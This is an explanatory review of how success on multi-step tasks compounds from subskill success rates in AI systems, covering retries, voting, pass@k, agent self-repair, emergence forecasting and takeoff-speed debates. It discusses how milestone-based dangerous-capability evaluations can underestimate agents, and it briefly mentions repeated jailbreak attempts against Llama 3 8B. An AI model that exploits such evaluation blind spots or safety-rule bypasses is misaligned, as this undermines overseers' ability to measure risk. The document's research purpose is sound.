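Failures to integrate information never occurred alone, probably because they usually resulted from an earlier mistake. But some runs involved harder tasks than others, so the overlap between failures doesn't cleanly measure how often they coincide within an attempt.

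### Agreement between repeated runs

When a model attempts the same task several times, agreement between the results can reveal uneven difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian examined METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. A standard curve predicted about 60%, assuming that runs are independent and that a model has the same chance of success on all tasks that take humans the same time.

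Most of the excess probably reflects uneven difficulty among tasks that take people equally long. Nguyen and Fithian therefore estimated a separate difficulty for each task. They also allowed for remaining correlation between runs of the same task, since a model can be better or worse at a particular task than its general ability would suggest. Because of this correlation, extra runs of the same task provide less new information, and retries succeed less often than they would if they were independent.

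Runs might also agree because they share a technical fault. Zhao compared METR runs launched close together with runs launched at different times and found no clear extra agreement among those launched together, but the test would usually have missed a correlation of 0.1.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) uses the same reasoning to check for hidden differences between tasks. If all tasks were equally hard and runs were independent, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed would be the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k. Uneven difficulty makes that chance higher.

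In *Bank-World* (2026), four models attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each in two settings. All eight attempts had the same result in only 37% of cases, far less often than in METR's data, partly because eight attempts have more chances to differ than METR's usual six. But the tasks still varied in difficulty. In one setting, two attempts by a model called Sol both succeeded 44% of the time. If the tasks were all equally hard, Sol would have succeeded in all eight attempts on about 4% of them, but it did so on 32%.

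Copies of one model also tend to make mistakes on the same questions. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of the same model each judged a teammate's state of mind. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. A calculation that used only each question's difficulty and each model's accuracy predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate, so uneven difficulty explained most of the agreement.

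A single difficulty rating per task may still be too simple. Ududec fitted METR's results with a formula that includes effects for both models and tasks, then looked for patterns in the remaining errors. The errors were no longer correlated between models, but they were still correlated within groups of tasks. This could mean that the tasks in a group rely on an ability that the formula omits, but Ududec did not identify the cause.

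Uneven difficulty also affects how short a task must be for an agent to complete it reliably. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, distinguished a task of average difficulty for its length from a task chosen at random from those of the same length. Both have the same 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon was about ten times shorter for the random task, because it might be very hard, which lowers the average chance of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for the average task and 0.8 minutes for the random one, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

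The size of this difference is uncertain. Moss first described METR's figure as the horizon for an average task, but withdrew this after METR staff explained that their curve already includes every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR also estimated horizons for randomly chosen tasks and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that Moss's horizons were too short because Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

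## Retries, checking and alternative routes

The product model assumes one attempt and no repairs, but real systems can often run an AI model several times, check its work after each step, or switch to another method. Each of these can raise the success rate well above what the product model predicts.

### Three repairs for a 20-step task

If a task has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, a single attempt at the whole task succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

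The simplest repair is to start again from the beginning. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k whole attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ

If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it completes the whole task in about 12% of attempts. With two attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. Reaching 90% takes 18 attempts, or 155 if the task has 40 steps, because each retry starts from the beginning and discards the steps that were already right.

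Retrying single steps avoids this waste. If a perfect check catches every error immediately and each step gets up to k tries, then

P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]ⁿ

If each step can be retried once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. The retries add only about two tries per attempt at the task.

Most checks miss some errors. If a check notices a share q of them and never rejects correct work, one retry per step gives

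P = [p + (1 − p)qp]ⁿ

If the check notices half the errors, the task succeeds about 32% of the time. Unlimited retries would raise this only to 34%, because an unnoticed error never triggers a retry. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves a general version, in which a task with N steps succeeds at least this often:

[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

Here R is the number of tries allowed per step, ρ is the highest chance that the check rejects a try, and α is the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. More tries shrink ρᴿ but leave α unchanged. To reach 90% in the 20-step example, the check would have to catch about 95% of errors.

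An accurate check can save a lot of work. The same paper describes a 100-step task in which the check rejects half of all tries and one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. With up to 12 tries per step, the task succeeds more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 tries on average. Restarting from the beginning after every rejection would take around 10³⁰ attempts.

Alternative routes are the third kind of repair. If m independent routes lead to the answer and each needs n subskills, the chance that at least one works is

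1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ

This is the same formula as for whole attempts, but it counts routes instead, so five 20-step routes give a 48% chance of success. Routes can also differ in length. Adding a single 10-step route to the original one raises success from 12% to 43%, mainly because the shorter route works 35% of the time on its own. The earlier suggestion that a better circuit inside a network eventually takes over from a worse one also relies on alternative routes.

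### How repair changes the curve

All three repairs bring the onset forward. If failures are independent, they can also make the rise steeper.

Suppose the error on each step follows the earlier power law, ε = cN^(−a). With k checked tries, a step fails only if every try fails, which has probability

εᵏ = cᵏN^(−ak)

Retrying therefore multiplies the exponent by k. On a logarithmic axis, one retry per step halves the width of the 10–90 window.

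Retrying the whole task steepens the curve in another way. With ten attempts, the task reaches 10% success when a single attempt works about 1% of the time, and 90% when a single attempt works about 21% of the time. The range from 10% to 90% success therefore no longer includes the slow climb from 21% to 90% on a single attempt. For a task with many steps, this range narrows from about 3.1/a to 1.1/a, measured in the natural logarithm of N.

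The table applies this to the 20-step task with a = 0.3. A resource level of 1 is the level at which a single attempt first succeeds 10% of the time.

| Method | Resources needed for 10% success | Resources needed for 90% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Ten whole attempts | 0.12 | 3.3 | 27 |
| One retry per step, all errors noticed | 0.025 | 3.9 | 156 |
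| One retry per step, half of errors noticed | 0.17 | 2,500 | 14,000 |

A check that misses half the errors barely narrows the window, because the missed errors still fall with the original exponent and soon outnumber the errors that remain after a retry.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* treats reasoning as a walk over a network of skills, in which a task requires certain skills in a fixed order. At each step the model may fail to pick the next required skill, or pick it but fail to apply it. Either failure uses up computation but loses no progress, so the model can use its retries on whichever steps need them.

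Suppose a task needs 20 skills, the model always picks the right one, and each try works 90% of the time. With a budget of 20 steps, there is no room for retries, and the success rate is 12%, as in the product model. If the model can retry failed steps, the success rate rises to 62% with 22 steps and 97% with 25. Two attempts at the whole task can use 40 steps and give a success rate of only 23%.

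A large step budget also makes the rise much steeper. With 40 steps available, success on the task goes from 10% to 90% as the success rate per try goes from 39% to 59%. If the odds of success on each try grow in proportion to training compute, that rise takes 2.2 times as much compute, compared with 23 times without retries. Without retries, the factor stays above about 22 no matter how many success rates are multiplied together.

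These results depend on the theory's assumptions of a perfect memory and a checker that always recognises success. The theory compares several strategies, including one long chain of reasoning, branching chains, picking the best of several attempts, and majority voting. The best choice depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. All the strategies need the same skills, so they are different ways of searching along one route.

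### When the same failure keeps coming back

A retry is worth much less if it tends to fail for the same reason as the first try. For two tries with a correlation of φ, the earlier formula for two dependent subskills gives the chance that both fail:

ε² + φε(1 − ε)

With φ at 0.2, one checked retry per step gives the 20-step task a success rate of 57% instead of 82%. The effect on steepness is larger, because the second term dominates as ε becomes small, and that term shrinks only as N^(−a). The retry then divides the error by roughly a constant, which moves the rise earlier without making it much steeper.

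A weak subskill that several routes share has a similar effect. A model that has misread an equation gains little from knowing five ways to solve it. If the shared subskill always works on some tasks and always fails on the rest, overall success can't exceed the fraction of tasks on which it works, however many routes the model has. With enough routes, the curve for the whole task becomes the curve for that subskill. With a = 0.3, the window of that curve spans a factor of about 1,500, and adding more routes doesn't change this.

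### What repeated sampling achieves

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeating whole attempts improves language models' results. They allowed up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem in mathematics and programming, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. An open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Models have since far surpassed these scores.

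If all the issues had been equally hard for the model and its attempts had been independent, 25 attempts would have fixed about 99% of them. In practice, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose much more slowly. For many models and tasks, the negative logarithm of coverage fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts.

On any one problem, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this pattern for individual problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The power law appears only in the average over problems, because a few very hard problems remain unsolved even after many attempts.

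They proved that for large k

−ln(average pass@k) ≈ Ak^(−b)

if the number of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. As an example, suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every problem had a success rate of 50% instead, only 0.1% would be unsolved after ten. With b at 0.3, ten times as many attempts would only halve the failures.

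The explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B. When attackers repeatedly tried to talk this model into breaking its safety rules, their success rose faster than any power law. They had succeeded on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the average. Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated b from the spread of single-attempt success rates. On artificial data, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly.

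Repeated sampling helps only if each attempt has some chance of success. None of the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* reports results on base-7 arithmetic for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model solved 8% of three-digit addition problems on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, but it solved no multiplication problems with seven or more digits in 32 attempts.

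### Recognising a correct answer

Researchers can calculate pass@k because they already know the answers. They usually generate N attempts, count the C correct ones, and work out the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the N − C wrong attempts) / (ways to choose k from all N)

If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A user benefits from this only if they find a correct attempt.

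Picking out a correct attempt is easy for a formal proof, which a program can check. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and a reward model, a model trained to score answers. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The share of problems for which these methods selected the right answer rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

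Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 1% of attempts give the right answer and 5% give the same wrong answer, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. The pass@k curve is therefore an upper limit on the success rate a user can get, and the actual rate can be far lower.

Automatic tests can also be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution. The tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems rejected at least one solution listed as correct. In a step-by-step task, a wrongly rejected step wastes a try, and an error that the tests miss can make all the later steps fail.

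### Voting at every step

Agreement is a better check when the steps are very small. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this check on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Their system made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

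If a correct answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If one call in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a three-vote lead reduces errors to about one move in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A two-vote lead gives only a 35% chance, and without voting the chance is practically zero. The actual run made no errors.

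Voting required at least three calls per move, or more than 3 million in total. The lead in votes that an answer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the expected cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each call, because votes agree only if the whole sequence of moves matches. With a 1% error rate per move, assigning 1,000 moves to each call would make a million-move task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

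The method also requires the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Someone must first divide the task into such steps, and in this experiment the researchers also supplied the strategy. A short computer program can solve the puzzle, so the experiment tested only whether a language model could follow instructions reliably.

Even on these tiny steps, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict. To reduce these shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

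Voting helped much less when Sinha and colleagues had models calculate running totals. It improved Gemma 3 12B's results only marginally, and written reasoning of about the same total length worked better. Voting may have helped so little because the model often made the same mistake in several samples, which a vote can't correct.

### How often models repair their own mistakes

Models do not reliably correct their own errors without outside feedback. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck the running total at every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

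Better models do not always correct a larger share of their errors. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7%. The strongest model may have had only difficult errors left. If models correct a smaller share of their errors as they improve, self-correction makes the capability curve start rising earlier but rise more gradually later.

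Agents that operate a computer can see what their actions did, which gives them some feedback. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in tasks from OSWorld, a test of desktop and browser work, and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. Typical repairs took two or three steps, though the longest took 78.

On the OSWorld tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. In the 20-step example, that difference would raise the success rate from about 33% to 50%, even if steps initially went wrong just as often.

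Repairing only some errors seemed to help little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. This is roughly what one would expect if a single remaining error can ruin the result, although runs with several errors may also have involved harder tasks. Some errors must have done no lasting harm, since agents completed some tasks without repairing any errors.

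Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, found much lower rates because they studied only mistakes that had already led to failure. They identified the decisive mistake in each of 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents, then restarted the agents right after the mistake or up to 25 steps later. The agents noticed something was wrong in 20–38% of the restarts, depending on the model. GPT 5.5 went on to complete the task in 21.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%, while the three weakest models managed less than 5%.

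Repair is itself a composite task, because an agent has to notice the error, find its source and undo the damage. Hints for the first two steps raised the recovery rate. The three strongest models together recovered in 18% of restarts without help, in 24% when told that they had made a mistake, and in 37% when also told its location and type.

Errors that produce no warning are harder to repair. *ASIWorld* (2026) reports that most agents in a simulated survival world eventually recovered from explicit error messages but often left out necessary steps when no message prompted them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch an early mistake, rather than because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. Zhao's arithmetic experiments, however, found more early errors in longer tasks, so the explanation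 may depend on the kind of work.

Delay makes repair harder too. The agents in the restart experiment could see only their last 20 screenshots. None recovered when they restarted 25 steps after the mistake, although only 180 of the 2,250 restarts came that late. Hu and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on 8,577 examples of successful repairs, which raised its recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.3%. The trained model still never recovered from a mistake made 20 or more steps earlier.

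## What the product model implies for forecasting and for sudden AI progress

An AI system can fail a composite task almost every time but succeed at each subskill often enough to measure. If the product model holds, forecasters can therefore use subskill success rates to predict when AI systems will start completing the task, even before any has done so.

Suppose a task needs ten subskills that all have the same success rate, s. At one model size s is 25%, and at ten times that size it is 50%. The task then succeeds about once in a million attempts at the smaller size and once in a thousand at the larger. Both rates are near zero, but if −ln s falls as a power law in model size, the two subskill measurements imply an exponent of 0.3, and the task should reach 10% success at about 39 times the larger size.

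Small measurement errors greatly change such a forecast. If the second measurement had been 55% instead of 50%, the predicted onset would be at 14 times the larger size, and if it had been 45%, at 180 times.

Meyerson and colleagues made a forecast of this kind before their million-move run on the Towers of Hanoi. They tested single moves chosen at random, then used the success rate to set up the voting and estimate the cost of the full run. The forecast was unusually easy to make because they knew the correct answer to every step. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as they added disks, so the rate measured on sampled moves applied to the whole puzzle.

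### Milestones in tests of dangerous capabilities

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues applied the same idea to safety tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task even once in many attempts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes how evaluators divide a task into milestones, start the agent at each one as if it had completed all the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates.

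If a task has five milestones that each succeed 20% of the time, the agent completes it about once in 3,100 attempts. Five hundred attempts at the whole task would probably all fail and reveal little about the success rate. Five hundred shorter runs, a hundred per milestone, would usually give an estimate of that rate to the right order of magnitude.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. They ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent got every milestone right in the prescribed order, only one task's true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval. When they counted any run with the right final answer as successful, seven of the ten true rates fell outside, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the true rates.

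The agents had found other routes to the answer, which the product leaves out. This error occurred even though the researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks. They expect larger errors on work such as debugging, where a programmer can often tackle problems in any order. In a safety test, such an underestimate makes an agent look less dangerous than it is.

Phuong's team used a second method for tasks where the agent couldn't get past a milestone. A human expert looks through several possible next actions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the ith action, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). The factor is 1/2 even when the agent's first choice was good. Over ten such steps the estimate falls to 1 in 1,024, although the agent might have succeeded every time without help. Højmark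 and colleagues found that these estimates correlated little with the true success rates.

A low score on the whole task can also mislead evaluators about the subskills. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents doing long security tasks, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing an item it had obtained earlier, but in most of its failures it had never obtained that item. Checkpoints separate the two problems by letting evaluators measure each subskill using only the runs that reach it.

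### What a record of failures rules out

Phuong's team tested each of a task's four milestones ten times and reported that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed every run. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what forty failures imply about an agent that can keep trying.

The success rates could be above zero despite the failures. An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at a milestone would still fail forty times in a row 2.5% of the time. With that 8.8% chance at each of the four milestones, it would complete all four in a single run about 0.006% of the time.

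The risk over many tries depends on how much progress a failure erases. If k milestones each succeed with a small probability p, and B is the number of tries at single milestones, the chance of completing the task is about

Bp^k if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning

(Bp)^k / k! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

Suppose an agent has 100 tries at a task with four milestones and a 0.1% success rate at each. Its chance of passing all four is about 1 in 10 billion if failures erase all progress, and about 1 in 280,000 if they erase none. For the Gemini record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can guarantee with 97.5% confidence that the risk stays below 1% for 185 tries if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 tries if the agent keeps its progress.

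Even these guarantees hold only if the agent has no alternative route and does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points. They also fail if successes share a hidden cause. For example, an agent that happens to have the right password may pass every milestone, even though each looked almost impossible when tested separately.

### Predicting emergence by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied whole tasks instead of dividing them into parts. They found that a language model that can't yet do a task when prompted with a few examples can often do it after fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models performed above chance.

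They fitted a simple curve in which accuracy stays flat until the pretraining loss falls to a threshold E, then rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to saved checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, then compared its predictions with the results of larger models from the same family. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 natural-log units of the true one. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict the threshold about four times in training compute ahead on MMLU and GSM8K, and about twice ahead on a common-sense test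 and a grammar test.

A fourfold lead in compute is short compared with the 1,000-fold lead at which, according to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI had predicted scores, but OpenAI did so on tasks where models already had some success. Snell and colleagues also predicted that the LLaMA 2 series would begin to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters. They couldn't check this because the largest model in the series had 70 billion.

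In the product model, fine-tuning might supply a missing subskill, such as understanding what the prompt asks for. That would fit the image models that had abilities plain prompts didn't reveal. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or speeds up its development, and they warn that it may work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

### A subskill as an early warning

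The most detailed recent forecasts are for very small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. This ability requires a pattern of attention to the previous token, and that pattern forms earlier.

Across 30 training runs that differed only in their random seeds, the ability typically appeared 975 steps after the pattern did, or about 15% of the training time. The runs gained the ability in almost exactly the same order as they developed the pattern (a rank correlation of 0.977). Training loss predicted this order equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without changing it, to new runs. It gave the right interval in ten out of ten cases with a wider network and nine out of ten with a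 new language.

Howe also built a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful on its own. In ten runs where the full ability couldn't develop, this attention pattern formed anyway, causing a false alarm in every run. Requiring early signs of the ability as well as the pattern eliminated all ten false alarms. The product model explains why the pattern wasn't enough, since one strong subskill doesn't show that the others are present.

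Halving the learning rate more than doubled the 975-step delay, so that figure was not universal either. A proportional rule held up better. In 80 runs under various conditions, the warning typically came 84% of the way through the time the ability took to appear. All these forecasts require knowing which internal component the ability needs, and nobody knows that for most abilities of large models.

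Many forecasters therefore ignore subskills. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods for predicting agents' benchmark scores. Some used training compute or release date directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a common factor behind many benchmarks. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the underlying difficulty is that, for many capabilities, researchers don't yet understand how they scale or relate to one another.

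### The case for sudden gains

If AI already has most of the abilities needed for valuable work, adding the last one could make much of that work possible at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses a version of this argument as "uneven skills". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) To replace a person at a task, a system needs "a minimal ability on all" of the skills involved. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, many of the others may be far better than a person's. For example, a car that can drive itself everywhere might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common.

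This argument holds only if every subskill is necessary and the last subskill, which sets the shape of the task's curve, improves quickly.

AI Impacts replies that people can often provide the missing ability. Drivers used computers for navigation long before computers could drive, so better navigation reached the roads gradually. The reply has limits, since a person who is steering can't easily make use of a computer's speed. AI Impacts had also looked at the history of technology and confirmed only about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress. It was not convinced that AGI would be an exception, though it considered the question open.

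The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a broader case for thresholds. Its page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* accepts that some measures of AI progress rise smoothly, but argues that this "doesn't mean that the results are always tame". Its example is nuclear fission, where a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and grows if each produces slightly more.

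A nuclear chain reaction also multiplies many factors, but the product model can't produce the same runaway growth. Multiplying 1,000 factors of 1.01 gives about 21,000, while 1,000 factors of 0.99 give about 0.00004. Success rates never exceed 1, so their product can't either. An AI system that speeds up its own improvement might behave like a chain reaction, but that would be a separate cause of sudden progress.

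### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that progress would be more gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will usually build it first. If the full version would transform the economy, the slightly worse one should do almost as much. Christiano therefore expected that before anyone built powerful AGI, "weaker AI systems will already have radically transformed the world".

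Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even that growth would be far faster than any in history.

The argument assumes that success is not all-or-nothing, so a system with a few weaknesses can still do part of the work, do it less well, or reach the goal by another route. On a strict composite task, a system whose subskills are only slightly worse may be much worse overall. With ten subskills, lowering the success rate of each from 99% to 97% reduces overall success from 90% to 74%. With a hundred, it reduces overall success from 37% to 5%.

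But a small difference in success rates can take a long time to close. Raising a subskill from 97% to 99% cuts its error to a third, which takes about 39 times the resources under a power law with an exponent of 0.3. Developers would probably build and sell several intermediate systems in that time. A system that succeeds 5% of the time is also useful if someone can easily recognise its successes. The product model therefore supports Christiano's view when errors fall slowly and people can check the results, and the opposing view when a late subskill arrives abruptly.

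Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions have precursors but denied that the precursors usually work almost as well. No flying machine before the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew nearly as well, and no pile of uranium before the first successful one sustained a slightly weaker chain reaction. This reply assumes that the parts are of little use until the whole works. Christiano's argument is stronger when the parts are useful on their own, as gliders and engines were.

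The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano was partly one of degree. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

### O-ring production

Economists use the same multiplication to describe production. Kremer, in *The O-Ring Theory* (1993), proposed that a firm's output depends on the product of the quality with which its workers perform each task:

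output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q lies between 0 and 1. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other parts worked.

In such an economy, skilled workers are worth more when they work with other skilled workers. Suppose two workers perform at 90%, two perform at 50%, and each product needs two workers. Pairing workers of equal skill gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units of output, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90.

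*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the product model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker then has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. Automation can raise a worker's income because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. The paper concludes that common measures of how many jobs AI threatens, which add up the risk task by task, overstate the losses when tasks depend on one another.

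They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve smoothly. For example, suppose a worker divides the day equally among three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. Output is the product of the three qualities, (1/3)³, or 0.037. A machine can do any task with quality m, at a cost of 0.2 per task. If the firm automates one task, the worker can spend half the day on each of the other two, so output is m/4, and automation is profitable only if m exceeds 95%. If it automates two, the worker can spend the whole day on the third, so output is m², and automation is profitable once m exceeds 66%. At that point, the firm goes from automating nothing to automating two tasks, and output jumps from 0.037 to 0.437.

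The firm's profit doesn't jump, because at that moment the machines cost as much as the extra output is worth. AI Impacts argues more generally that if crossing a threshold is very valuable, developers will spend heavily to cross it early. A technical measure can then jump while value minus cost rises smoothly.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also finds that productivity can respond non-linearly to better AI. In its model, firms can let AI carry out several consecutive steps.

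### Why broad measures rise more smoothly

Even if every single task has a steep curve, total progress can be gradual because tasks reach their onsets at different times. Suppose tasks need anywhere from 1 to 1,000 subskills, and all subskills follow the same power law. The earlier formula, P = exp(−ncN^(−a)), then puts the onset of a task with n subskills at

ln N = (ln n + ln c − 0.83) / a

The onsets therefore spread over ln(1,000)/a, or 6.9/a natural-log units of resources, while the 10–90 window of any one task is only 3.1/a wide.

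The table shows the result for a = 1. A resource level of 1 is the onset of the one-subskill task. The index is the average over many tasks whose subskill counts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000.

| Resources | 1 subskill | 10 subskills | 100 subskills | 1,000 subskills | Index of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 79% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
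| 100 | 98% | 79% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 79% | 10% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.8% | 98% | 79% | 97% |

Every task rises by 69 percentage points in a single tenfold step, but the index never gains more than about 32 points in one step. The range over which the index rises from 10% to 90% is about 6.2/a wide, twice that of a single task. A forecaster could extrapolate the index fairly well without being able to predict which task would work next.

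The smoothing fails if models lack a subskill that many of the tasks require. Suppose 60 of the 100 tasks in an index require a model to remember what it did the day before, and current models succeed at everything else in each of those tasks 80% of the time. If a new model goes from never remembering to always remembering, the index jumps by 48 points.

*SkillFocus* (2026) mapped the capabilities required by tasks in four benchmarks. On three of them, at least 86% of tasks needed more than one capability. But for the median pair of capabilities, at most 17% of the tasks that needed either one needed both. This suggests that a single missing capability would usually hold back performance on only part of a benchmark, although a median doesn't rule out a capability that nearly every task needs.

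How fast progress looks also depends on which tasks are measured. According to a comment in the discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, it is fairly likely that progress will look fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mainly on how much weight they give to AI research compared with other intellectual work.

Capability that rises gradually with resources can still rise quickly in calendar time. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated that going from AI that could readily do 20% of tasks to AI that could do all of them would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute. Effective compute combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. In the report's simulations, which include rising investment and AI's own contribution to AI research, the median time for that increase was three years.
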